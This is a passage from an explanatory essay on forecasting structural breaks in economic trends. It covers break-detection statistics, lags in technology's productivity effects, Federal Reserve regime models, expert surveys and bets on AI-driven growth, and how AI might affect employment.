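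Muehlhauser's position seems the strongest. A hit rate of 45 percent might be excellent for hard predictions and terrible for easy ones, and nobody can tell how hard these were without a comparison from the time. The evidence of overconfidence is better, at least for Kahn and Wiener, because they indicated how sure they were.

### Five, ten and twenty-five years ahead

When change is very rare, a five-year forecast of "no change" is hard to beat, and even the nuclear specialists only matched it. People can do better where disputes are already visible, as with borders.

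Forecasts made ten years ahead still have a fairly good record. At that range, Tetlock's forecasters clearly beat the base rate on both subjects. Kurzweil's 1999 predictions were less accurate at twenty years than at ten. Those for 2009 were true or weakly true about as often as they were false or weakly false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

For forecasts 25 years ahead, the evidence supports predicting which of several known candidates is most likely to change, if the change is slow and people understand its causes. It gives some support to forecasts of totals with a lot of momentum, such as population, but little to dates for inventions and even less to forecasts of how people will live with them. Even Tetlock's results are probably close to a best case, since he picked questions that gave forecasters a fair chance and the period was fairly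 calm. None of his questions was about what a new technology would do to society.

Famous forecasts are an especially poor guide because people remember the ones that turned out strikingly right or wrong. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten predictions, and each prediction has a 30 percent chance of coming true. One or two people will probably get at least eight right by luck, and anyone who hears only about them will think long-range forecasting works. Someone who hears only about the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, may decide it never works. Keynes's essay can mislead in either direction, depending on whether people quote its forecast of income or of working hours. The remedy is to choose a source before checking its accuracy and then score every prediction in it, as Albright's panel did with Kahn and Wiener's 100 predictions.

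## Telling whether a break has begun

Forecasters have rarely known decades ahead when a trend would break. Those who revise their forecasts every year have an easier task, because they only have to notice the break once it has begun. But at first a structural break looks like a few unusual years, and telling them apart can take a decade or more of data.

### Testing for a break

If the forecaster has a date in mind, such as the year a technology went on sale, she can use a test that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. She fits one rule to the whole series, then fits separate rules to the years before and after the date, and compares the errors. Two rules always fit at least as well as one, so she checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

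In the simplest case, each rule is just an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year on average for 20 years and by 2.5 percent for the next 20, and that single years typically differ from their period's average by 1.5 points. If she squares each year's error and adds them up, she gets about 100 with one average for all 40 years and 90 with two averages. Chow's test divides the improvement by the remaining error per year:

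F = (100 − 90) / (90 / 38) = 4.2

The 38 is the number of years minus two, one for each average she estimated. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 4.1 only about one time in twenty, so this series barely passes.

The test is valid only if she chose the date without looking at the series. If she tried every date and kept the one with the largest F, a high value was more likely to arise by chance. F would then have to reach about 8.6 to give the same confidence, and for this series it does not.

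Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the usual method for finding breaks whose dates are unknown in 1998. It tries every way of cutting the series into two stretches, then three, and so on, and picks the cuts that give the smallest total squared error. It adds another cut only if the error falls by more than it would by chance in a search that wide. Each stretch needs a minimum length, commonly 15 percent of the series. With 80 years of data that is 12 years, so the method can't find a break that began five years ago, and people watching a new technology usually care about breaks that recent.

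Break tests work better on the technology itself, where the changes are larger. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) tested patent series from 1980 to 2019 and found breaks mostly after 2010. This is good evidence that the amount of inventing changed, but it doesn't show whether wages or employment did.

### How long the wait is

A simple calculation shows how long a forecaster might have to wait. Suppose annual productivity growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average of n years then has a standard error of 1.5 divided by the square root of n. For a lasting rise to stand two standard errors above the old average, she needs

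n = (2 × 1.5 / rise)²

years of data.

| Lasting rise in yearly growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 |
| 1 point | 9 |
| 2 points | 3 |
| 3 points | 1 |

A rise in annual growth that is twice as large takes about a quarter as long to detect. A rise of 1 percentage point would be a very large change for an economy, adding about 28 percent to output per hour after 25 years, but it would still take nine years to detect.

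Even the nine-year estimate is optimistic. After nine years, a true rise of 1 point has only about an even chance of passing the test, because noise is as likely to make the measured rise too small as too large. For an 80 percent chance, she needs about 18 years. The formula also assumes that she knows the old average exactly. If she estimated it from 20 years of data, the nine years become about 17. Repeating the test every year also makes a false alarm more likely. The wait is longer still for rare events such as wars. Clauset thought the long peace would have to last a century or more.

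She can shorten the wait by looking where people use the technology most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one industry produces 5 percent of national output and its productivity growth rises by 6 percentage points. That raises national growth by 0.3 points, and it would take 100 years to distinguish the increase from normal yearly variation. In the industry's own data, the increase would be clear after one year, even if growth there varies twice as much from year to year.

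The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) takes this approach. Since generative AI arrived, productivity in the American information sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. Researchers at Stanford and the payroll company ADP do something similar for jobs, with a dashboard that tracks 4.6 million workers by occupation. But anyone who searches enough industries will find one that has sped up by chance, so it helps to name the industry beforehand. The information sector is an obvious choice, which makes the St. Louis Fed's result more convincing.

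### Dating the Industrial Revolution

Even in hindsight, economists disagree by about two centuries over when sustained growth began in Britain, although people usually place the start of the Industrial Revolution between about 1760 and 1800.

Bouscasse and colleagues dated the start of productivity growth to about 1600 by comparing wages with population. England's population and wages were both almost the same in 1630 as in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of workers on the same land would have earned more. After 1630, wages and population began rising together, which suggests that productivity was growing. The most likely date is 1600, but in the simplest version of their model there is a 40 percent chance that growth began after 1640 and a 27 percent chance that it began after 1680.

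They chose the date of the later speed-up rather than estimating it, allowing for a break in 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution. A 2023 draft had put the break around 1770. The size of the speed-up is even less certain. After it, productivity grew by 19 percent per decade in the simplest version of the model, 16 percent once they added capital, and 5 percent once they also let land become less important.

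Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2023), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, put the British transition at 1812 and the American one at 1875, without using any data from those years. In their model everyone farms at first, and once the transition begins, the share of workers in farming falls by a constant percentage each year. They measure that percentage from data since the Second World War and work backward to when the share was 100 percent:

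years since the start = ln(1 / farm share) / yearly rate of decline

For example, if 5 percent of workers were farming in 1950 and the share was falling by 2.2 percent a year, the transition began 136 years earlier, in 1814. The estimated date is sensitive to the rate, since a decline of 2 percent a year gives 1800 and 2.5 percent gives 1830.

Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke check their date of 1812 against national income figures, and British growth was lower before then and rose afterwards. But their formula requires all British workers to be farming in 1812, and only about a third still were. Bouscasse and colleagues cite research by Wallis, Colson and Chilosi, who estimate that the farm share began its long fall around 1600. So the share of workers in farming can support a date of 1812 or around 1600, depending on whether one extrapolates backward from recent estimates or uses early ones.

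The two dates also mark different changes. Productivity may have started growing around 1600, while growth that kept speeding up began two centuries later. The first change added only about 0.2 percent a year, so if yearly growth had been as noisy as in the example above, detecting that change would have taken 225 years, even with perfect statistics.

### Why the effects come late

A forecaster may also have to wait years for any effect to appear. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

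Most of the delay came from the design of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Owners packed the machines around the shaft, often on several floors, and had to turn the whole system even to run a few machines. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved relatively little. The large gains came when they put a motor on each machine. They could then build on a single floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But that usually required a new building when the old one still worked.

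David was writing about computers as much as motors. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth did not speed up until the late 1990s, more than 20 years after the start of the information technology revolution.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, gives another reason for the delay. To use a new technology well, firms have to retrain people and reorganize their work. Official statistics include the cost of doing this but mostly leave out what it produces. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and the firm takes 10 of them off production for a year to redesign the work around new software. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The next year, all 100 work in production and make 110 units. Measured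 productivity rises by 22 percent, although the firm is only 10 percent more productive than when it started. A graph of measured productivity dips and then rises, like a J.

They estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16 percent higher than the official figure, once this hidden investment in computing is included. If they are right, part of the apparent slowdown after 2005 was measurement error.

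Because of lags, a flat series in the early years is weak evidence that a new technology will have little effect. But someone who expects a boom can always reply that it is still early. To avoid this, a forecaster can write down beforehand how long a lag she would accept. She also needs a reason to think the new technology will take as long as electric motors did, since software, unlike the motors, doesn't need a new building.

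### American productivity since the 1990s

Economists at the regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have been looking for breaks in American productivity for more than 20 years. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) uses a model in which the economy occasionally switches between two regimes, one where productivity growth averages 1.3 percent a year and one where it averages 3.0 percent. The model calculates how likely recent data would be under each regime and uses the result to update the probability that growth is now high.

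In a simplified version, suppose growth varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the forecaster starts with a 20 percent probability that the economy is in the high regime. One year of 3 percent growth is about 1.9 times as likely in the high regime as in the low one, so the probability rises to 32 percent. After three such years it is 63 percent. A year of about 2.15 percent growth, halfway between the two regimes' averages, leaves the probability unchanged.

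The real model also uses wages and consumption, which tend to follow the same trend as productivity. *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) introduced this approach. According to the Cleveland Fed, the model would have detected the speed-up of 1997 and the slowdown of 2005 within about two years, using only the data available at the time. The formula above gives about three years for a change of that size. The model is faster partly because it uses the extra series and partly because it assumes that only two growth rates are possible, so it doesn't have to estimate the size of the change. If growth rose to 6 percent, the model would only classify the economy as being in the high regime.

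The model looks less reliable when judged by what economists using it wrote at the time. In late 2006, Kahn and Rich reported in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* that the trend "remains strong despite recent weak productivity data". Economists now think the slowdown had begun the year before. The model has also given several false alarms, mostly around recessions.

Revisions to the data can matter as much as new data. In August 2024 the model still put the economy in the low-growth regime. By November its estimated probability of high growth was 41 percent, largely because government statisticians had revised the figures back to 2018. The revisions raised productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year, and wages and consumption by more.

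The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a similar model. It puts the probability of high growth at the end of 2025 at 57 percent based on labor productivity, or output per hour, but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity, which also accounts for the machines and software that people work with. Spending on data centers and AI software can raise labor productivity without raising total factor productivity.

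The San Francisco Fed finds some reason for optimism because a similar gap opened in the mid-1990s, just before a long boom. When it reran the model with data only up to 1997, the results were also inconclusive. But this is a single precedent, and the results would also have been inconclusive before a rise that did not last.

The latest figures should barely change anyone's mind, because productivity grew 2.1 percent over the whole year, almost exactly halfway between the two regimes (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter, but by only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. The other three quarters therefore averaged only about 1.6 percent.

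Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes that AI's effects aren't clear in the aggregate data. In July 2026, more than 200 economists signed a statement calling for urgent work on the economics of AI. Anton Korinek, one of the organizers, said it was extraordinarily hard to anticipate what would happen next (Lichtenberg, *'We are driving in the fog'*, 2026).

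### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Some people expect a much larger break, in which AI makes growth accelerate without limit. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked what the economy would look like as it approached such a break. He defined a singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year.

In his model, firms produce things with labor and with "information capital", meaning computers and software, which improves very quickly. The outcome depends on how easily firms can substitute one for the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, firms keep shifting toward the input that improves fastest, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, labor becomes a bottleneck, and even enormous improvements in computing eventually stop mattering. In one simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information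 capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth exploded after about 70 years. Wages exploded too, even though almost all income went to the owners of capital.

Nordhaus derived several signs from the model, looked for them in American data up to about 2015, and also checked whether output was badly measured.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labor and capital above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
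| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s, much slower since 1970 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
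| Rapid growth hidden by poor measurement | No broad speed-up in industries that use computing | Negative |

He called the two positive results weak. In his simulation, rapid growth becomes obvious when capital receives about 80 percent of income. If capital's share kept rising as it has since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100. Extending the trend in information capital gives a date more than a century away. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

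The negative results are more persuasive than the dates. Nordhaus got the dates by extending straight lines, but he was testing the hypothesis that these quantities will speed up. If AI starts replacing labor faster than computers did, capital's share will also rise faster. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that the tests were evidence against a singularity soon. Based only on outside-view economic arguments, the commenter would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50 percent, but would still leave a meaningful chance that it comes early.

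The productivity data since then can update only the second test, which is still negative. Growth of 2.1 percent is slightly below the average since the Second World War. Even if the economy has entered the Federal Reserve economists' high regime, it would only be matching its pace from 1947 to 1972. A jump to 20 percent growth would be obvious within a year without a statistical test. The tests are therefore useful only as an early warning, and we don't know how early the warning would come because nobody has seen a singularity.

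### Forecasting once a break seems likely

A forecaster who suspects a break usually has to issue her next forecast before she can confirm the break. In two books published in 1998 and 1999, the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry worked out which forecasting rules recover best after a break. They also found that shifts in the average damage forecasts much more than other changes do.

Suppose growth averages 2 percent a year, and half of any departure from that average carries over into the next year. After a year of 3 percent, a forecaster would predict 2.5 percent. If the carry-over rises from half to 80 percent and she doesn't notice, her forecasts will be too low after good years and too high after bad ones, so the errors will roughly cancel. If instead the average shifts to 4 percent and she doesn't notice, growth will be about 4 percent every year and she will keep forecasting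 about 3 percent, which is too low every time. Her long-range forecasts will be worse, because they drift back to 2 percent.

Clements and Hendry recommended forecasting rules that correct for their latest errors. If last year's forecast was 1 point too low, the forecaster adds 1 point to this year's and gets the correct figure, 4. The forecasters Lucas described did much the same when they adjusted the constants in their models. A no-change forecast also recovers quickly, because it uses the latest value instead of the old average. For a series with a slope, such as life expectancy, the forecaster can restart the line from the latest figure and measure the slope over recent years. None of these rules can predict the break itself, so the first forecast will still miss it.

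But they also react to noise. The next table compares three rules for forecasting next year's growth when yearly growth varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. It gives average squared errors, so lower is better.

| Rule | No shift | 1-point shift, after one year | 1-point shift, after five years | 3-point shift, after one year | 3-point shift, after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
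| Keep the old average | 2.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Use the latest value | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Average the last five years | 2.70 | 3.34 | 2.70 | 8.46 | 2.70 |

When nothing has changed, using the latest value instead of the old average doubles the squared error. The latest value is better only if the shift is larger than 1.5 points. After a real shift of 1 point, she would still do better to keep the old average, although it is now wrong. The five-year average is a reasonable compromise for small shifts, but it catches up slowly with large ones.

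So how fast to react depends on how large a break she thinks is plausible, and she can't learn that from the recent data. It helps to know what sustained the trend. In the two-regime example, three years of 3 percent growth raised the probability of the high regime from 20 percent to 63 percent. If she had started at 50 percent because the new technology was already replacing something the old trend depended on, the same three years would have raised it to 87 percent.

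## Combining the trend and the break in one forecast

A forecaster who suspects a break but can't confirm it doesn't have to choose between "the trend will hold" and "everything will change". She can give each possibility a probability, make a separate forecast for each, and combine them in what statisticians call a mixture forecast. If p is the chance of a break, the average outcome is

combined forecast = p × forecast if the trend breaks + (1 − p) × forecast if it holds

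Suppose employment in a town has been growing by 1 percent a year. There is a 20 percent chance that its main factory will close and employment will fall by 4 percent; otherwise, the trend will continue. The combined forecast is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 1 = 0, or no growth. That would be about right on average across many such towns, but in this example the town's employment will either grow by 1 percent or fall by 4 percent. A forecaster should therefore report both forecasts along with the average.

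### Learning from past breaks

If a series has broken several times, those breaks are evidence about how often new ones will come and how large they will be. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) turns this idea into a forecasting method. It assumes that each stretch between breaks has its own average and variability, and that these all come from one common distribution. The next break should therefore change little if the past stretches were much alike, but the more they differed, the more uncertain the forecast for the period after a break has to be.

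They tried the method on the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. In monthly data from 1947 to 1997 they found six breaks, roughly one per hundred months. If the chance of a new break is a steady 1 percent a month, the chance of at least one is 11 percent within a year and 45 percent within five years, so a possible break gets more weight in longer-range forecasts. Suppose the interest rate has averaged 5 percent since the last break and would on average move to 3 percent after a new one. The combined forecast is then 4.8 percent for one year from now and 4.1 percent for five years from now. The full method also allows for several new breaks and for uncertainty about how many have already occurred.

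Pesaran and his coauthors then forecast the rate for 1998 to 2002. Their typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 for three standard methods that ignored future breaks. This is encouraging, but all the forecasts started from December 1997, and one event, the steep fall in interest rates after 2000, probably accounts for much of the advantage.

The method also assumes that the next break will resemble earlier ones. Applied to American economic growth since the Second World War, it would predict further changes of a percentage point or two and assign almost no probability to growth of 15 percent. A forecaster who thinks a new technology might cause a much larger break has to add that possibility and estimate its probability some other way.

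### A survey about three futures

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts and members of the public for all the parts of a mixture forecast: the probability of three scenarios for AI, forecasts of the US economy in each, and an overall forecast. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 who study policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

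The scenarios describe what AI will be able to do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

- *Slow progress.* AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- *Moderate progress.* AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
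- *Rapid progress.* AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 13 percent probability, and the public gave it 18 percent. The next table shows each group's median forecasts, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in early 2025.

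| Group | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049, overall | The same, with rapid progress | Labor force participation in 2050, overall | The same, with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) | 60.0% | 57.7% |

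For the late 2020s, economists also expected growth of 2.5 percent overall (range 1.0 to 4.0 percent) and 3.3 percent with rapid progress (range 1.2 to 5.5 percent). Even the overall figure was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts Karger and colleagues compared it with.

The economists' range for labor force participation in 2050 after rapid progress is 45.5 to 61 percent. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the median decline, about 10 million workers, to AI and most of the rest to an aging population. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050 after rapid progress, compared with 75 percent in their overall forecast and 71 percent in 2023.

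These would be large changes, but none would take the United States outside its historical range. Growth averaged about 4.1 percent from 1951 to 1973, participation was lower before most women took paid jobs, and the richest tenth last owned 80 percent of wealth in 1939.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 121 ended up in the final sample. Just two of the economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other prominent people. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but people willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts may think differently from those who declined, and reweighting can't correct for that.

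### What the economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues found that the economists disagreed far more about how fast the economy would grow in a given AI scenario than about which scenario would occur. About 84 percent of the variance in their growth forecasts for the late 2020s was each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent was disagreement about growth in a given scenario, and 0.3 percent was disagreement about which scenario would occur. For participation in 2050, disagreement about effects made up 40 percent of the variance, and disagreement about the pace of AI made up 0.2 percent. The study was testing a common assumption that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ because some forecasters expect powerful AI soon and others don't, which the economist Tom Cunningham had also concluded from published forecasts.

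So these economists mostly disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. This result is less certain than the percentages make it look, because "rapid progress" has no upper limit. Two economists who give it the same probability may be imagining AI systems with very different capabilities, and the calculation would count that difference as disagreement about economics. The result also concerns disagreement among economists, whereas Cunningham compared economists with people in the AI industry, so both findings could be right.

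### Why a median can hide a break

The economists' figures allow a simple check. If growth is 3.5 percent with a probability of 14 percent, and the overall average is 2.5 percent, then growth in the other two scenarios must average

(2.5 − 0.14 × 3.5) / 0.86 = 2.3 percent

Now suppose that rapid progress would instead bring growth of 15 percent. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, give that figure for 2030 in the most extreme of their three scenarios. If nothing else changes, the average rises to

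0.14 × 15 + 0.86 × 2.3 = 4.1 percent

The median, which growth has an even chance of exceeding, hardly changes. The next table assumes that growth in each case follows a bell curve, with the spreads that Karger and colleagues estimate for the economists' long-range forecasts.

| | Rapid progress brings 3.5% | Rapid progress brings 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Median growth | 2.5% | 2.8% |
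| Chance of growth above 10% | 0.1% | 14% |

The two forecasters in the table would report almost the same median, even though one thinks an economic explosion has about a one-in-six chance. If the second forecaster replaced 15 percent with 100 percent, her median would still be 2.8, because a median depends on how much probability lies above it, not on how far above.

When the probability of a break is close to a half, the median forecast is extremely sensitive to it. With 15 percent growth in the rapid case, raising the chance of rapid progress from 45 to 55 percent moves the average from 8.0 to 9.3 percent, but the median from 5.0 to 11.3 percent. Some AI researchers give probabilities on either side of a half. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI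 more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. The two agreed that this was not a huge difference, but their median growth forecasts could be far apart even if they expected the same growth to follow.

The average can also mislead. In the second column, growth is likely to be near 2 percent or near 15, and 4.1 is unlikely. Averaging growth rates also understates the expected size of the economy. After 20 years, the economy would be 1.6 times as large at the lower rate and 16 times as large at the higher one. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 3.7 times, which is what steady growth of 6.7 percent would produce. It is therefore best to publish the whole distribution, or at least the chance of passing some high threshold. Forecasters of ordinary growth have the same problem on a smaller scale. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) points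 out that the median of a survey of macroeconomists doesn't show dispersion or skew, and plots the 10th and 90th percentiles next to it.

Medians from different survey questions can also be inconsistent with each other, even if each respondent's answers are consistent. The following numbers are invented.

| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
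|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2.8% |
| B | 40% | 4% | 2% | 2.8% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 2% | 5.2% |
| Median | 40% | 10% | 2% | 2.8% |

Combining the first three medians gives 5.2 percent, but the median overall forecast is 2.8. Karger and colleagues also asked each person for a median, and even one person's medians don't have to add up the way averages do. The 2.3 percent above is therefore only a rough consistency check. The economists' forecasts for the late 2020s happen to pass a similar check. Their medians for the three scenarios, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent, combine to 2.5 percent, which is also their overall median.

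### Whether the economists rely too much on past growth

The economists think there is a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress, yet they expect growth close to its recent average. Karger and colleagues concede that their survey may be partly responsible, because it displayed historical data prominently and respondents may have stayed too close to it. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself all expected slower progress than occurred over the 18 months to October 2026. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin.

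These errors, though, were about what AI can do. They are a good reason to put the probability of rapid progress above 14 percent, but much weaker evidence about how fast the economy would grow afterwards, which is what the economists mainly disagree about.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, lists the economists' most common reasons for expecting so little. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Work that still needs people will slow the rest. Power plants, chip factories and data centers take years to build, and an aging population, less immigration and trade wars will reduce growth regardless of AI. Several economists added that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

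Moll and Imas, two economists who fully expect an explosion in AI capabilities, make a similar case in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years needs five conditions to hold at once: firms automate quickly across the whole economy, people keep spending heavily on whatever AI produces, there are buyers and investors for all the extra output, AI doesn't cause destructive cyberattacks, and AI automates research. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 percent. They are probably not independent, since AI good enough to automate research would also help automate everything else, so the true chance could be much higher.

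Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that becomes ten times as large in that time grows by 16.6 percent a year. This comparison makes double-digit growth sound less modest, but an astonishing outcome is still possible.

Moll and Imas call growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that they aren't making a forecast. Their figure is higher than the surveyed economists' median of 3.5 percent for rapid progress, even though they are arguing against fast growth. This suggests that 3.5 percent is on the low side for a world in which machines outperform people at most tasks. The surveyed economists' reasons support a long delay better than they support a permanently small effect, and by 2050 AI would have had twenty years to spread.

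Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups still disagree because of their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. If so, more news about AI may not resolve the disagreement.

### Revising the weights

A forecaster updates a mixture by asking how likely the new evidence was in each scenario. Suppose growth in the late 2020s averages 4 percent. The surveyed economists expected about 3.3 percent with rapid progress and 2.4 percent otherwise, and their forecasts were more spread out for rapid progress. With bell curves of those widths, growth of 4 percent is about 1.3 times as likely in the rapid case. The odds of rapid progress start at 14 to 86, or 0.163, and so

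new odds = 0.163 × 1.3 = 0.21

which is a probability of 17 percent. Five years of excellent growth would move an economist with these views by only three points, because she expected the scenarios to look so similar in the growth figures. Someone who expected 15 percent growth in the rapid case would have to react very differently. For her, 4 percent would be strong evidence that the explosion had not started, though it could still come later.

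It makes more sense to revise the chance of rapid progress by looking at what AI can do, since that is what the scenarios describe, and then use the growth figures to revise the forecast within each scenario. There are signs that the estimated chance of rapid progress has already risen. In February 2026, economists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave it a median chance of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. The two panels contained different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. The panel's growth forecast for the late 2020s under rapid progress was 3.0 percent, slightly lower than the main survey's.

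How much such a revision matters depends on how fast growth would be under rapid progress. Doubling the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 28 percent adds less than 0.2 percentage points to average growth if rapid progress brings 3.5 percent growth, but 1.8 points if it brings 15 percent.

### Bets on very fast growth

In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033.

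A bet forces both sides to define their claims precisely. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. They name the official data series and exclude AI systems from the population, even if government statisticians later include them. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and important, and sides with Moll.

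At odds of four to one, a bet on fast growth breaks even on average if the probability of fast growth is 20 percent. MacAskill's side therefore probably puts the chance above 20 percent and Moll's side puts it below, though we can't tell from the bet by how much. But if fast growth makes everyone rich, a dollar may be worth less to the winner. If it were worth half as much, betting on fast growth would be worthwhile only at a probability above one third.

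The economist Bryan Caplan dealt with part of this problem in an earlier bet against Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to accelerate growth enormously. Barnett wins if the world economy grows by more than 30 percent in a single year before 2043. They bet shares, $2,000 worth against $500 worth at 2023 prices, because $2,000 in cash would be trivial if Barnett turned out to be right, as Caplan explains in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Caplan expects bottlenecks to prevent growth that fast, especially political ones like building permits that take a decade.

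A single bet may settle very little. Suppose MacAskill's side thinks the chance of 15 percent growth by 2033 is 30 percent and Moll's side thinks it is 2 percent. If it happens, the odds shift by a factor of 15 toward MacAskill's view. If it doesn't, they shift by a factor of only 1.4 toward Moll's, because MacAskill's side also thought this more likely than not. Bets on lower thresholds and earlier dates, such as 5 percent growth by 2029, would be more informative, because the two sides would expect different results and wouldn't have to wait until 2034 for them.

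## Testing claims about AI and jobs

The argument that AI won't cause lasting mass unemployment, because no earlier technology did, needs more support than a count of precedents. The rule of succession gives a different probability depending on which precedents are counted. A forecaster also has to find out what kept people employed after earlier technologies and whether AI changes it. Before that, she has to decide what to measure, because a technology can harm workers a lot without raising unemployment.

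### What the unemployment rate misses

The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose that, of 100 adults, 60 have jobs and 3 are looking for work. The unemployment rate is 3 out of 63, or 4.8 percent. If 10 people lose their jobs and give up looking, the rate rises only to 3 out of 53, or 5.7 percent, even though a sixth of the jobs are gone. The participation rate, which is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, shows the loss much better, falling from 63 percent to 53 percent.

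Something like this has happened slowly to American men. About 97 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in the mid-1950s, compared with about 89 percent in recent years. Economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from technology. The share for all adults kept rising until about 2000 because so many women took paid jobs, so the overall figure didn't show the decline among men.

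Wages can also lag far behind output. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared the two in Britain during and after early industrialization.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen argues that the new machines made capital more valuable while it was still scarce, so profits took a growing share of income. Owners invested much of those profits, and once there was enough capital, demand for workers raised wages. Over the full 120 years, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold and wages about 2.5-fold. A forecast in 1780 that wages would keep pace with output would therefore have been nearly right for 1900 but badly wrong for 1840. Most people alive in 1780 had died by 1840. The estimated size of the lag depends on the wage and price data, and the economic historian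 Gregory Clark found faster wage growth before 1840 than Allen did.

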